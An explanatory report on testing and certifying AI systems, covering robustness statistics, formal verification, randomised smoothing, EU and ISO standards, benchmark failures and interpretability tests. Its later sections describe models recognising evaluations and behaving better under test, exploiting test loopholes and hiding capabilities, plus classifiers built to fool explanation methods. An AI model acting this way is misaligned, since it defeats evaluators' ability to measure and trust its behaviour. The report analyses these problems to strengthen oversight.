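Now suppose the tool passes all of 2,000 separate tests. Its measured failure rate is zero, which meets any threshold, but its true rate is probably not zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

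(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. That would mean 150 failures a year in a hospital network that processes 100,000 such images annually. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurred, it would need about 47,000 tests in all.

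These numbers assume that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. The company learns less from ten images from each of 200 patients than from one image from each of 2,000 patients, because a system that fails on one image of a patient is more likely to fail on the others.

For very rare failures, the draft refers to methods from reliability engineering that search for failures more efficiently. One, multi-level splitting, breaks the path to a failure into stages. If a random disturbance has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the first of five stages, and the same chance of moving from each stage to the next, the chance of a failure is one in 100,000. The tester can estimate each of these one-in-ten probabilities from a modest number of samples. ISO warns that such methods give no guarantee, since the search can miss a region where the network fails.

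Attackers pose a different problem because they do not pick disturbances at random. A failure that occurs once in a million random trials may be easy for an attacker to find. Under the draft, testers attack the system and count its errors, with a fixed limit on how much they may change the input. A common technique, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that pushes the network towards a wrong answer. The result shows only how well the system resists the attacks in the test. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

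### What a mathematical proof guarantees

Testing every possible input would show whether a neural network is robust, but even a colour image of ten by ten pixels has 256³⁰⁰ possible versions. Formal methods avoid this problem by reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once. Part 2 of the series, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers these methods.

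The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Take an image x, a network f and a limit ε on the size of the change. The network is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε.

Robustness here means only that the answer stays the same. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes this from being "robustly correct", which requires the right answer for every x′. A certificate should state which of the two it covers.

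One way to find a proof is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a tiny network might report a collapsed lung whenever the score 2a − b + 0.5 is above zero, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. If a can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and b anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the score must be between 1.0 and 1.6. The score is therefore always above zero, so none of the infinitely many permitted changes can alter the answer.

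In a real network, the verifier passes such ranges through one layer after another, and they tend to become wider than they should be. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a calculation that treats the two terms of a − a as unrelated puts the result between −0.2 and 0.2, although the true result is always zero. If the final range includes both answers, the verifier has proved nothing. It can then split the set of inputs into smaller pieces and try again, which takes time. According to ISO, the outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

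A standard that uses formal methods must specify how to treat inconclusive cases. Counting them as failures is safe, but it penalises systems that are merely hard to analyse. Leaving them out would reward makers for building networks that no tool can analyse.

ISO also points out that a local guarantee applies only to the sample image. If the company proves local robustness for 950 of 1,000 X-rays, none of those proofs covers the next patient's X-ray. The company can only estimate a 95% chance that local robustness can be proved for that X-ray, with an interval from about 93.6% to 96.4%. Each proof also covers only the changes that someone has expressed as a formula, which is easy to do for small changes in brightness but not for a new brand of scanner.

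Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, are practical when each input has a clear meaning. Networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions are the standard example. Each network in one well-known set has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state a rule for a range of situations and try to prove it. For a system that acts repeatedly, Part 2 also covers "reachability", meaning whether the system can ever reach a forbidden state such as a collision.

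### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analysed, builds a new classifier around an existing network. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds separate random noise to each, has the network classify them, and returns the most frequent answer. The method works with networks of any size or design because it uses only their outputs.

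Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The new classifier's answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than the radius

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. When there are only two possible answers, the formula shortens to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

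The proof is based on the worst case. Among all networks that give answer A with probability p_A on the noisy copies, the most fragile one separates its two answers by a straight boundary at right angles to the attack. If the attacker shifts the image by a distance d, this network's probability of answer A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and no other network with the same p_A does worse. The probability stays above one half exactly as long as d is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

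Suppose the X-ray tool answers "collapsed lung" on 90% of noisy copies, with σ = 0.5 on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64. An attacker could change each of 100 pixels by up to about 16 of 255 brightness levels without affecting the answer.

In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so the tester estimates a lower limit from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. The rule of three applies here too. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.37. Ten times as many copies would raise R only to about 1.72.

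The guarantee also applies only to the new classifier, so a hospital has to run the noisy procedure on every patient's X-ray, which takes many more calculations. Stronger noise extends the radius but hides detail. In the 2019 experiments on photographs, accuracy on undisturbed images fell from 67% to 44% as the noise level σ rose from 0.25 to 1. A collapsed lung can appear as a faint line, so a similar loss of accuracy in diagnosing it could cause more deaths than any attacker would.

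Averaging the radius over a test set can also mislead. Researchers have often reported this average, and *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* criticises the practice. A classifier that guarantees a radius of 0.5 on each of ten images has the same average as one that guarantees 2.5 on two easy images and nothing on the other eight. A pass mark should instead specify a radius and the minimum share of images that must reach it.

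### How large a network a verifier can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools can prove such properties directly. Networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier with an older design. Some of its test problems allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528, so its inclusion does not mean that verifiers can handle it in general.

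Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because they combine their inputs in ways that are hard to bound. The competition's benchmark for transformers that classify images uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Large language models have many billions of parameters, which puts them far beyond the reach of such proofs. Evaluators instead rely on methods such as red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour.

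Proofs take a lot of computing time even for small image classifiers. One team trained networks to be easy to verify, then gave a leading tool up to 1,000 seconds per image to check 10,000 images on each network. The table shows four of the six networks. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small pictures, and 2/255 means that each pixel may change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels.

| Test images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy on undisturbed images | Proved robust and correct | Unresolved |
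|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At 2/255, the standard network scores clearly higher than the wide one on proved robustness, but the wide network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6% if all the unresolved images turned out to be robust. The score therefore depends partly on the verifier and its time limit. A standard with a pass mark for proved robustness would have to specify both and revise them as the tools improve.

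The tools can also be wrong. The winner, α,β-CROWN, resolved 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition and had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, NeuralSAT, resolved 2,637 and had 94 such results. The organisers include some problems with known answers to catch these errors, and in the longer term they want tools to produce proofs that others can check. An assessor who relies on a verifier should first test it on known cases, as with any laboratory instrument.

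Formal proofs are thus a realistic requirement for small networks with few inputs, like those in aircraft systems. For the X-ray tool, they can supplement but not replace a statistical test.

### Who should set the threshold

Part 3 is a horizontal standard, which means it applies to AI in every sector. Tamponi and colleagues object that such standards are too general for robustness, because providers have to interpret them and may do so arbitrarily or comply only superficially. Their paper appeared shortly before the draft of Part 3, which they thought promising but unlikely to contain enough detail. The draft supports that prediction, since it has providers choose their own threshold.

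Their central argument is that the right test depends on the use, the data and the model. They compare two medical studies that used neural networks to detect disease in images. In one, researchers looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples and exposed the network to six types of deliberate attack. In the other, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on American ones. Both studies reported how well the network separated sick from healthy patients before and after the disturbance, but the tests were otherwise almost completely different.

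The example is weaker than it looks, because the kidney cancer network's training and test images also came from different sources, and someone could attack a chest X-ray system too. The studies may differ because the researchers were asking different questions, in which case a horizontal standard could require both tests. The argument is much stronger for thresholds, because no single figure for an acceptable drop could suit both a tool that finds collapsed lungs and one that sorts job applications.

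Tamponi and colleagues propose horizontal standards to define terms and principles, and standards for each domain to set out the relevant risks. Each domain would also have a catalogue of disturbances, with their causes and ways to reduce their effects. The European standards organisations would maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute. Supervised test environments, known as regulatory sandboxes, would show whether a system also works in realistic conditions.

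A repository's main advantage is that it could change faster than a standard. But providers' contributions would only be informative, so following them would give no presumption of conformity. Providers also have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass. The standards organisations would need independent experts to screen the proposals, and their committees are already struggling to finish the horizontal standards.

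In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that general standards should not set thresholds, because the tolerable error depends on the sector and a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define families of tests with "hooks" where each sector's standard can insert its own limits. A clinical standard could then demand a minimum share of sick patients found and of healthy patients cleared, while a rail standard could use the same tests with different limits. Because the tests would be shared, laboratories would need only one set of skills and tools.

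The two papers propose largely the same final structure. The open problem is the period before the sector standards exist, which could last for years. During that time each provider decides how much loss of performance is acceptable and has to persuade an assessor, if there is one, through its documentation. The X-ray company at least faces a notified body that can challenge a lenient threshold. For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it would choose the threshold, run the test and judge the result.

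The case against general thresholds does not justify every gap in the draft. How to treat sampling error, for example, does not depend on the sector. A horizontal standard could require that the upper end of the confidence interval meets the limit, and that makers report every attempt at a test and publish the threshold next to the result. Bisconti and Galisai themselves want confidence intervals for safety-relevant measures, and reports on how much results vary between runs and types of hardware. Under such rules, a hospital could see that one maker allowed itself a drop of 5 points and another only 2, and choose accordingly. People whose job applications go through a hiring system cannot choose the system, so sector standards are most urgent for such systems.

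## Testing the safety of general-purpose models by a common method

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no fixed use. The same model may translate a letter, write software and answer medical questions. Its developer therefore cannot define the inputs that the system should handle, which is the first step of ISO's robustness method. Without that definition, nobody can draw up a sensible list of disturbances.

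The right response is also harder to specify. A blurred X-ray should get the same diagnosis as a clear one, but two very different summaries of a document can both be good. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a proposed testing standard on the website of BSI, Britain's national standards body, describes the output of generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) as "less bounded and predictable" than that of other systems.

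Like an X-ray tool, a general-purpose model can be dangerous when it performs badly. It can also be dangerous because it performs well, for instance if it gives competent help to someone planning a cyberattack. A test that only measures drops in performance would miss this second danger.

### Capabilities, safeguards and a written argument

Developers and outside evaluators usually begin by testing whether a model can do something dangerous. The cheapest tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An uplift study costs much more because it measures how much better people do a task with the model than with an alternative such as an internet search. Both methods require "elicitation", which means bringing out the model's full ability, because a low score is not reassuring if a better prompt would have doubled it.

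If the model does have a dangerous capability, evaluators test the safeguards that should keep people from using it. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, for example, or added a filter that blocks harmful answers. Red teamers try to get round these safeguards, and their success depends heavily on how often they may try. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

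1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A safeguard that "blocks 99% of attacks" may therefore be weak protection against a patient attacker.

The developer then writes an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a weak model the argument can be short, since the model could not help a criminal much even without safeguards. For a strong one, the developer has to explain how well the safeguards hold, who might try to defeat them and how much damage would follow. An assessor can check the test results behind the argument, but there is no formula for deciding from those results whether the risk is acceptable.

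### The draft standard on benchmarks and red teaming

Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing systems that take text prompts and return text. Two government agencies, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, call it the first international standard of its kind and expect it to make test results easier to reproduce and compare (*Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

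The project is at an early stage. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, dates the ballot on the proposal to June 2025, and DIN dates the start of the project to that September. In mid-2026 ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the beginning of the preparation stage, with a first draft from the working group. The result will be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, and not a full international standard.

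The drafters plan to cover what an assessment should examine, how to run benchmarks and red teaming, and how to interpret and document the results. But according to the BSI page, the document will be a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that will not set numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. Evaluators will presumably also decide how often to repeat each prompt.

This leaves a large gap. Suppose one laboratory tries 200 independent prompts and another tries 20,000, and neither gets a harmful answer. Both could follow the standard and report zero failures, but by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of harmful answers is about 1.5% for the first and 0.015% for the second. Requiring evaluators to report this limit as well as the number of failures would fix much of the problem without setting a number of prompts.

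The planned red teaming covers only attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The proposal's stated reason is that governments and companies mostly red-team through prompts.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium that makes the safety benchmark AILuminate, is one contributor to the draft. It says the question behind the standard is what makes a benchmark useful, including how to keep one relevant as AI advances. Two other parts of the same ISO/IEC series already cite its benchmarks as examples. The consortium has relevant experience, but it also has an interest in the standard defining a good benchmark in a way that its own products meet.

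### What evaluators already agree on

More detailed guidance exists outside ISO. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU that also run joint tests, completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, run each test item several times and report the uncertainty in the result. It also advises them to keep complete logs and record the exact version of the model, the prompts and the settings. If a second language model grades the answers, it recommends that people check a sample of the grades.

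The network's most specific advice is about prompts. Evaluators often try many prompts to find the one that works best, and if they try them on the questions used for the final score, that score will be too high. The network therefore suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's items for tuning and keeping the other 20–30% for the final test, with a handful set aside for first experiments.

That separation makes the final result less precise. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that gets half right has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If 100 questions remain for the final test, the margin grows to about 10 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a standard would do better to require a minimum number of questions set aside for the final test.

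The guidance deals mainly with automated tests of capability. It excludes red teaming, uplift studies, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. NIST has drafted similar practices for automated benchmarks (AI 800-2). According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, the draft says such tests work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Attacks on safeguards are not stable, because attackers change methods whenever old ones stop working. So agreement is most advanced on automated capability tests, which are the easiest to standardise.

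### What Singapore learned from 17 applications

Singapore's work on the standard draws on practical experience from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which its media and technology authority, IMDA, and IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders.

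The AI Verify Foundation required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. For example, an application may fail because it retrieves the wrong document, even if the model summarises that document perfectly.

The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for offensive or harmful content in applications open to the public. They mostly built test data for the particular use and often added red teaming or simulated conversations. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that nobody has the right test data ready. It recommended checking intermediate steps as well as final answers. The two most popular grading methods were human review and language models acting as judges. The foundation considers automated judges necessary at scale, provided people calibrate them.

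A later case shows how local the relevant risks can be. The pilot's successor began in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), and included a customer service chatbot. Testers checked the chatbot for false statements and data leaks, and for answers that might offend religious, political or racial sensitivities or show disrespect to royalty. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that developers cannot "copy-paste" safeguards from one setting to another.

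These findings limit what a common method can do. A bank cannot rely on a model's general benchmark results to learn whether its own chatbot gives correct mortgage advice. But a model's ability to help with a cyberattack depends much less on which bank uses it, so it makes sense to test the model itself for that once.

The pilot was too small and too selective to show how often applications fail. It paired each application with one tester, so it also could not show whether two testers would reach the same verdict, which is the evidence a certification scheme needs most. Participants asked for standards on what to test and how, and for a way to accredit testers.

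### How the EU lets developers set their own limits

The EU has a separate set of rules for the developers of the most advanced models. They can use a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part on severe risks. It names four that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
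- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each of these risks, the developer defines "tiers" based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached so far. The developer then tests the model, estimates the risk, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the developer must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. The developer also sends a report to the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, with a detailed justification and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

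The code sets no common threshold. Two developers might give their models the same cyberattack tasks and find that both models solve half of them. If one developer requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 40% and the other once it solves 60%, only the first has to act before release. Both may still comply with the code if they justify their choices. Under a standard with a common threshold, both would face the same decision.

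Fixing the limits in advance seems to constrain developers less than CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests. CSET argues that a developer cannot then adjust its tolerance shortly before a release. But developers only have to finalise their framework, the document that contains the tiers, two weeks before they put a model on the market, and they may revise it later if they record how and why. A developer could therefore choose a limit after seeing early results, much as the maker of an X-ray tool could under ISO's draft on robustness, although the AI Office would at least see the reasons.

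The Commission also asks for only five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, five samples will include a harmful one about 5% of the time. These samples can help an official understand the test but are too few to check the score, although the office may ask for more.

There are good reasons not to set a numerical limit yet, because nobody knows which benchmark score corresponds to a given probability of a catastrophe, and a limit written into a standard could be out of date before the standard is published. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, is still working on more basic questions. IEC (2026) lists a July report on whether it is feasible to grade AI systems on benchmarks according to their complexity and use.

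The code's approach may also work while few companies are involved. Its drafters assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, and officials can closely read that many justifications, but not hundreds. A reasonable next step would be to require the same tests and reporting format while letting developers set their own risk limits. Regulators could then see which developers tolerate more risk, and would have a basis for setting a common limit later.

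### Whether a score can support a certificate

Companies are moving ahead before the standards are ready. In October 2026 BSI launched several AI assurance schemes, including one on the performance of large language models, according to Singal's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (2026). Such a certificate is useful only if the tester and the buyer interpret the score behind it the same way.

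Test scores depend on much more than the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the prompt format, the settings and the software around the model as part of what a test measures. Scores also depend on how attempts are counted. A model that solves a task on 20% of independent attempts scores 20% if the test averages them, but 89% if one success in ten attempts is enough.

A model might score 95% on a test with a setup adapted to it but only 70% with a standard one. If the pass mark were 90%, it would pass with the first setup and fail with the second. A certificate therefore has to state the setup used, and a standard has to specify which setup counts. For tests of dangerous capabilities, this should be the setup that gives the highest score, because a criminal would also look for the best setup.

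Leaked questions also distort scores. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions without having seen them, but 200 of the 1,000 were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score about 68%. The inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test that rewards harmless answers, which is the worse mistake.

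*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of such problems. It identifies 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 ways to reduce the danger. It then applies a scoring method called BenchRisk to 26 benchmarks. BenchRisk assigns each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1. The risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may gradually tune their models to it, a problem with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and AILuminate earns 0.56 points.

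The totals run from 0 to 100, where 100 means a benchmark has dealt with every known problem. "Longevity" in the table means how well a benchmark should keep its value over time.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 |
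| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 |

None of the other benchmarks scored above 28 for longevity. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the academic habit of publishing questions so that others can repeat the work. The two leading benchmarks keep important parts secret. If developers had AILuminate's automated judge, they could use it to filter out every answer it would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a result, which conflicts with the aim of reproducible testing. Having an accredited laboratory hold the secret questions could be a compromise.

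BenchRisk's scores warrant some caution. They rest on expert estimates and on what benchmark authors disclose about their methods, not on measurements of how often a benchmark misled someone. When five of the researchers scored one benchmark separately, they reached only moderate agreement. AILuminate shares an author with BenchRisk, but so do two other benchmarks that scored only 21 and 0 for longevity.

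Keeping a test secret also cannot stop it from becoming too easy. Scores on ARC-AGI-Private, a set of reasoning puzzles, improved relatively little between 2019 and mid-2024, but by 2025 McGregor and colleagues reported that the original challenge was over. The best model scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, when Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025, and later models have scored far higher.

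These gains may be real, but they still make a test less useful. A low score on a test of dangerous capability can support the argument that a model is too weak to do harm. Once every new model scores high, the test can no longer support that argument, and developers need a harder test or must rely on their safeguards. Because an ISO standard takes so long to write, it should not name particular questions. It could specify the method and require a separate body to replace the questions regularly.

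### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but recent models often recognise when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

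A model does not need to intend any deception for this to matter. It may simply have learned to be more careful when a prompt looks like an exam. Suppose that it gives harmful answers to 5% of risky requests in ordinary use, but to only 0.5% when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Evaluators will measure a rate of

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%,

less than a third of the true figure. More prompts would narrow the confidence interval, but around the wrong number.

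A model might hide what it can do when tested for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission includes this in the code's definition of deception and wants developers to allow for underestimated capabilities in their safety margins. But nobody can calculate a suitable margin without knowing how much capability the model hid.

Evaluators can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and look for remarks about being tested. The International Network advises them to report these remarks with the score. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. Until researchers solve it, a pass shows mainly that the model behaved well under test conditions. Evaluators can make those conditions more realistic, and developers can compare the test results with the model's behaviour after release. If the two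 differ, the evidence from actual use should count for more.

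## What an interpretability standard can require

Good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test, so some researchers want certifiers to look inside the model as well. Laws and standards often mix this demand for interpretability with two easier ones, transparency and explainability. Transparency concerns the information a maker provides about a system, explainability concerns the reasons for an output, and interpretability concerns how far people understand the internal workings that produce the output.

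The hypothetical maker of X-ray software could publish an excellent manual for a tool that produces results without explanation. It could add a coloured map showing which parts of the image led to each result, and its engineers might still not know how the network gets from pixels to a diagnosis. An assessor can check the manual by reading it, but needs an experiment to check the map. Checking an account of how the network works requires research that is far from finished.

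### What the existing texts ask for

ISO/IEC documents define "transparency" in two ways. Under ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), a system is transparent if stakeholders receive relevant information about it. An older ISO/IEC report defines transparency as "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, adopts the older definition. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, a system with a good manual but secret code is transparent only under ISO/IEC 12792.

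ISO/IEC 12792 sorts information into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system, the model and the datasets. The items include uses the maker rules out, the procedure for building the model, the origin of the data and access to internal elements. As a taxonomy, the standard lists what a maker might disclose and leaves stricter rules to later standards for particular industries or regions. DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach, with eight guiding questions such as what to disclose, to whom and when.

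Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's capabilities and limits, human oversight, maintenance and logging. The instructions must also state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested, which goes further than the disclosure rule in Article 15. But the Act requires information on explaining outputs only "where applicable", so a system that cannot explain its outputs does not obviously break the rule.

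VDE, which sells advice on the subject, calls Article 13 one of the most rigorous transparency frameworks in the world. That is a fair description of the documentation it requires, but the article contains no measure of whether deployers interpret outputs correctly. Such a measure would be easy to design. A maker could give 50 radiologists the instructions and 20 sample results, then count how many mistake a score of 0.7 for a 70% chance of a collapsed lung.

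prEN 18229-2 is the European standard that should supply the detail for Article 13. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described Part 2 of the series as the draft on accuracy and robustness, but by July Portail Qualité listed it as the one on transparency. In early November VDE still described it as a draft containing terms, requirements and guidelines, so it cannot yet give a presumption of conformity. The draft of Part 3, on human oversight, which DIN published in August, has one clause on helping the people in charge to interpret outputs and another on testing for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

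ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), known as TS 6254, describes the aims of different audiences and a range of methods, and gives guidance on choosing among them. Its annex on limitations covers explanations that people over-interpret or that are too persuasive. Because the document is a catalogue of methods, a product cannot fail it. DIN (2023) likewise describes its own explainability guide as "not a requirements specification".

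The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 distinguishes two kinds of explanation, and this distinction is the most useful part of the document for a future requirement. A "rationale" identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a "justification" is information that would be sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shows that when Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. This answer is a valid justification because the method gives the right result, but it is a false rationale because the model did not use that method.

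### Levels that an assessor can check

IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE, comes closer to a graded test. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe its levels of transparency as measurable and testable. Winfield and colleagues, who worked on the standard, set out the levels of the draft in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency* (2021). Users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers each have a separate scale. The scale for users runs roughly as follows:

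| Level | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs |

A hospital could ask for level 3 in a contract, and an assessor could confirm within a day that the X-ray tool has a button that produces an explanation. This makes level 3 easier to check than a phrase like "sufficiently transparent". However, the levels are based only on which functions exist, so a tool that gives wrong explanations could still meet level 3. Requiring true explanations would take a test of **faithfulness**, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model did.

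### A deletion test and how it misleads

The most common test of faithfulness removes what the explanation ranks as most important and measures the effect. Suppose the X-ray tool divides each image into 100 squares and ranks them by importance. The tester covers the five highest-ranked squares and calculates

drop = score for the original image − score for the covered image.

Suppose the tool's score for "collapsed lung" falls from 0.92 to 0.30, a drop of 0.62. When the tester instead covers five squares at random, several times over, the average drop is 0.05. The ranking has clearly picked out squares that affect the score. A standard could set a pass mark by requiring a minimum difference between the two drops across several hundred images, with a confidence interval.

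The result depends on how the tester covers the squares. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and a collapsed lung leaves a dark area in the chest. A black square may therefore resemble more air and keep the network's score high, whereas a grey one may lower it. The same explanation could fail with black squares and pass with grey ones, and neither kind of image occurs in a hospital. A standard would have to specify one covering method, or require testers to use several and report all the results.

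Networks can also rely on two clues at once. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) found that a network trained to detect collapsed lungs did better on patients whom doctors had already treated with a drain. The network ranked an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without in 94% of comparisons when the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain, but in only 77% when that patient had none.

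Suppose the hypothetical tool has the same habit, and its score is

s = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − d),

where e is the evidence from the edge of the lung and d the evidence from a drain. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.99. Covering the drain lowers it only to 0.90, a drop of 0.09. A tester would conclude that the drain hardly matters, although the drain alone is enough to produce a score of 0.9. The remedy is a second test that keeps the highest-ranked squares and covers everything else. A standard that required only the deletion test could reject an honest explanation that exposed the tool's reliance on drains.

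Retraining the network on the covered images deals with the problem of unnatural inputs, because the network learns what covered squares look like. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) used this approach on three collections of photographs and found that many popular methods identified important pixels no better than random choice. But retraining produces a different network from the one on sale, so the result is better evidence about a method in general than about a particular product.

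A maker could also cheat by designing a system to mislead the explanation method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but switched to a harmless rule on the artificial records that two popular explanation methods generate. The explanations then pointed to the harmless rule. This is the same "Volkswagen problem" in a much simpler system than a language model. An assessor who chooses the method of covering in secret would make such cheating harder.

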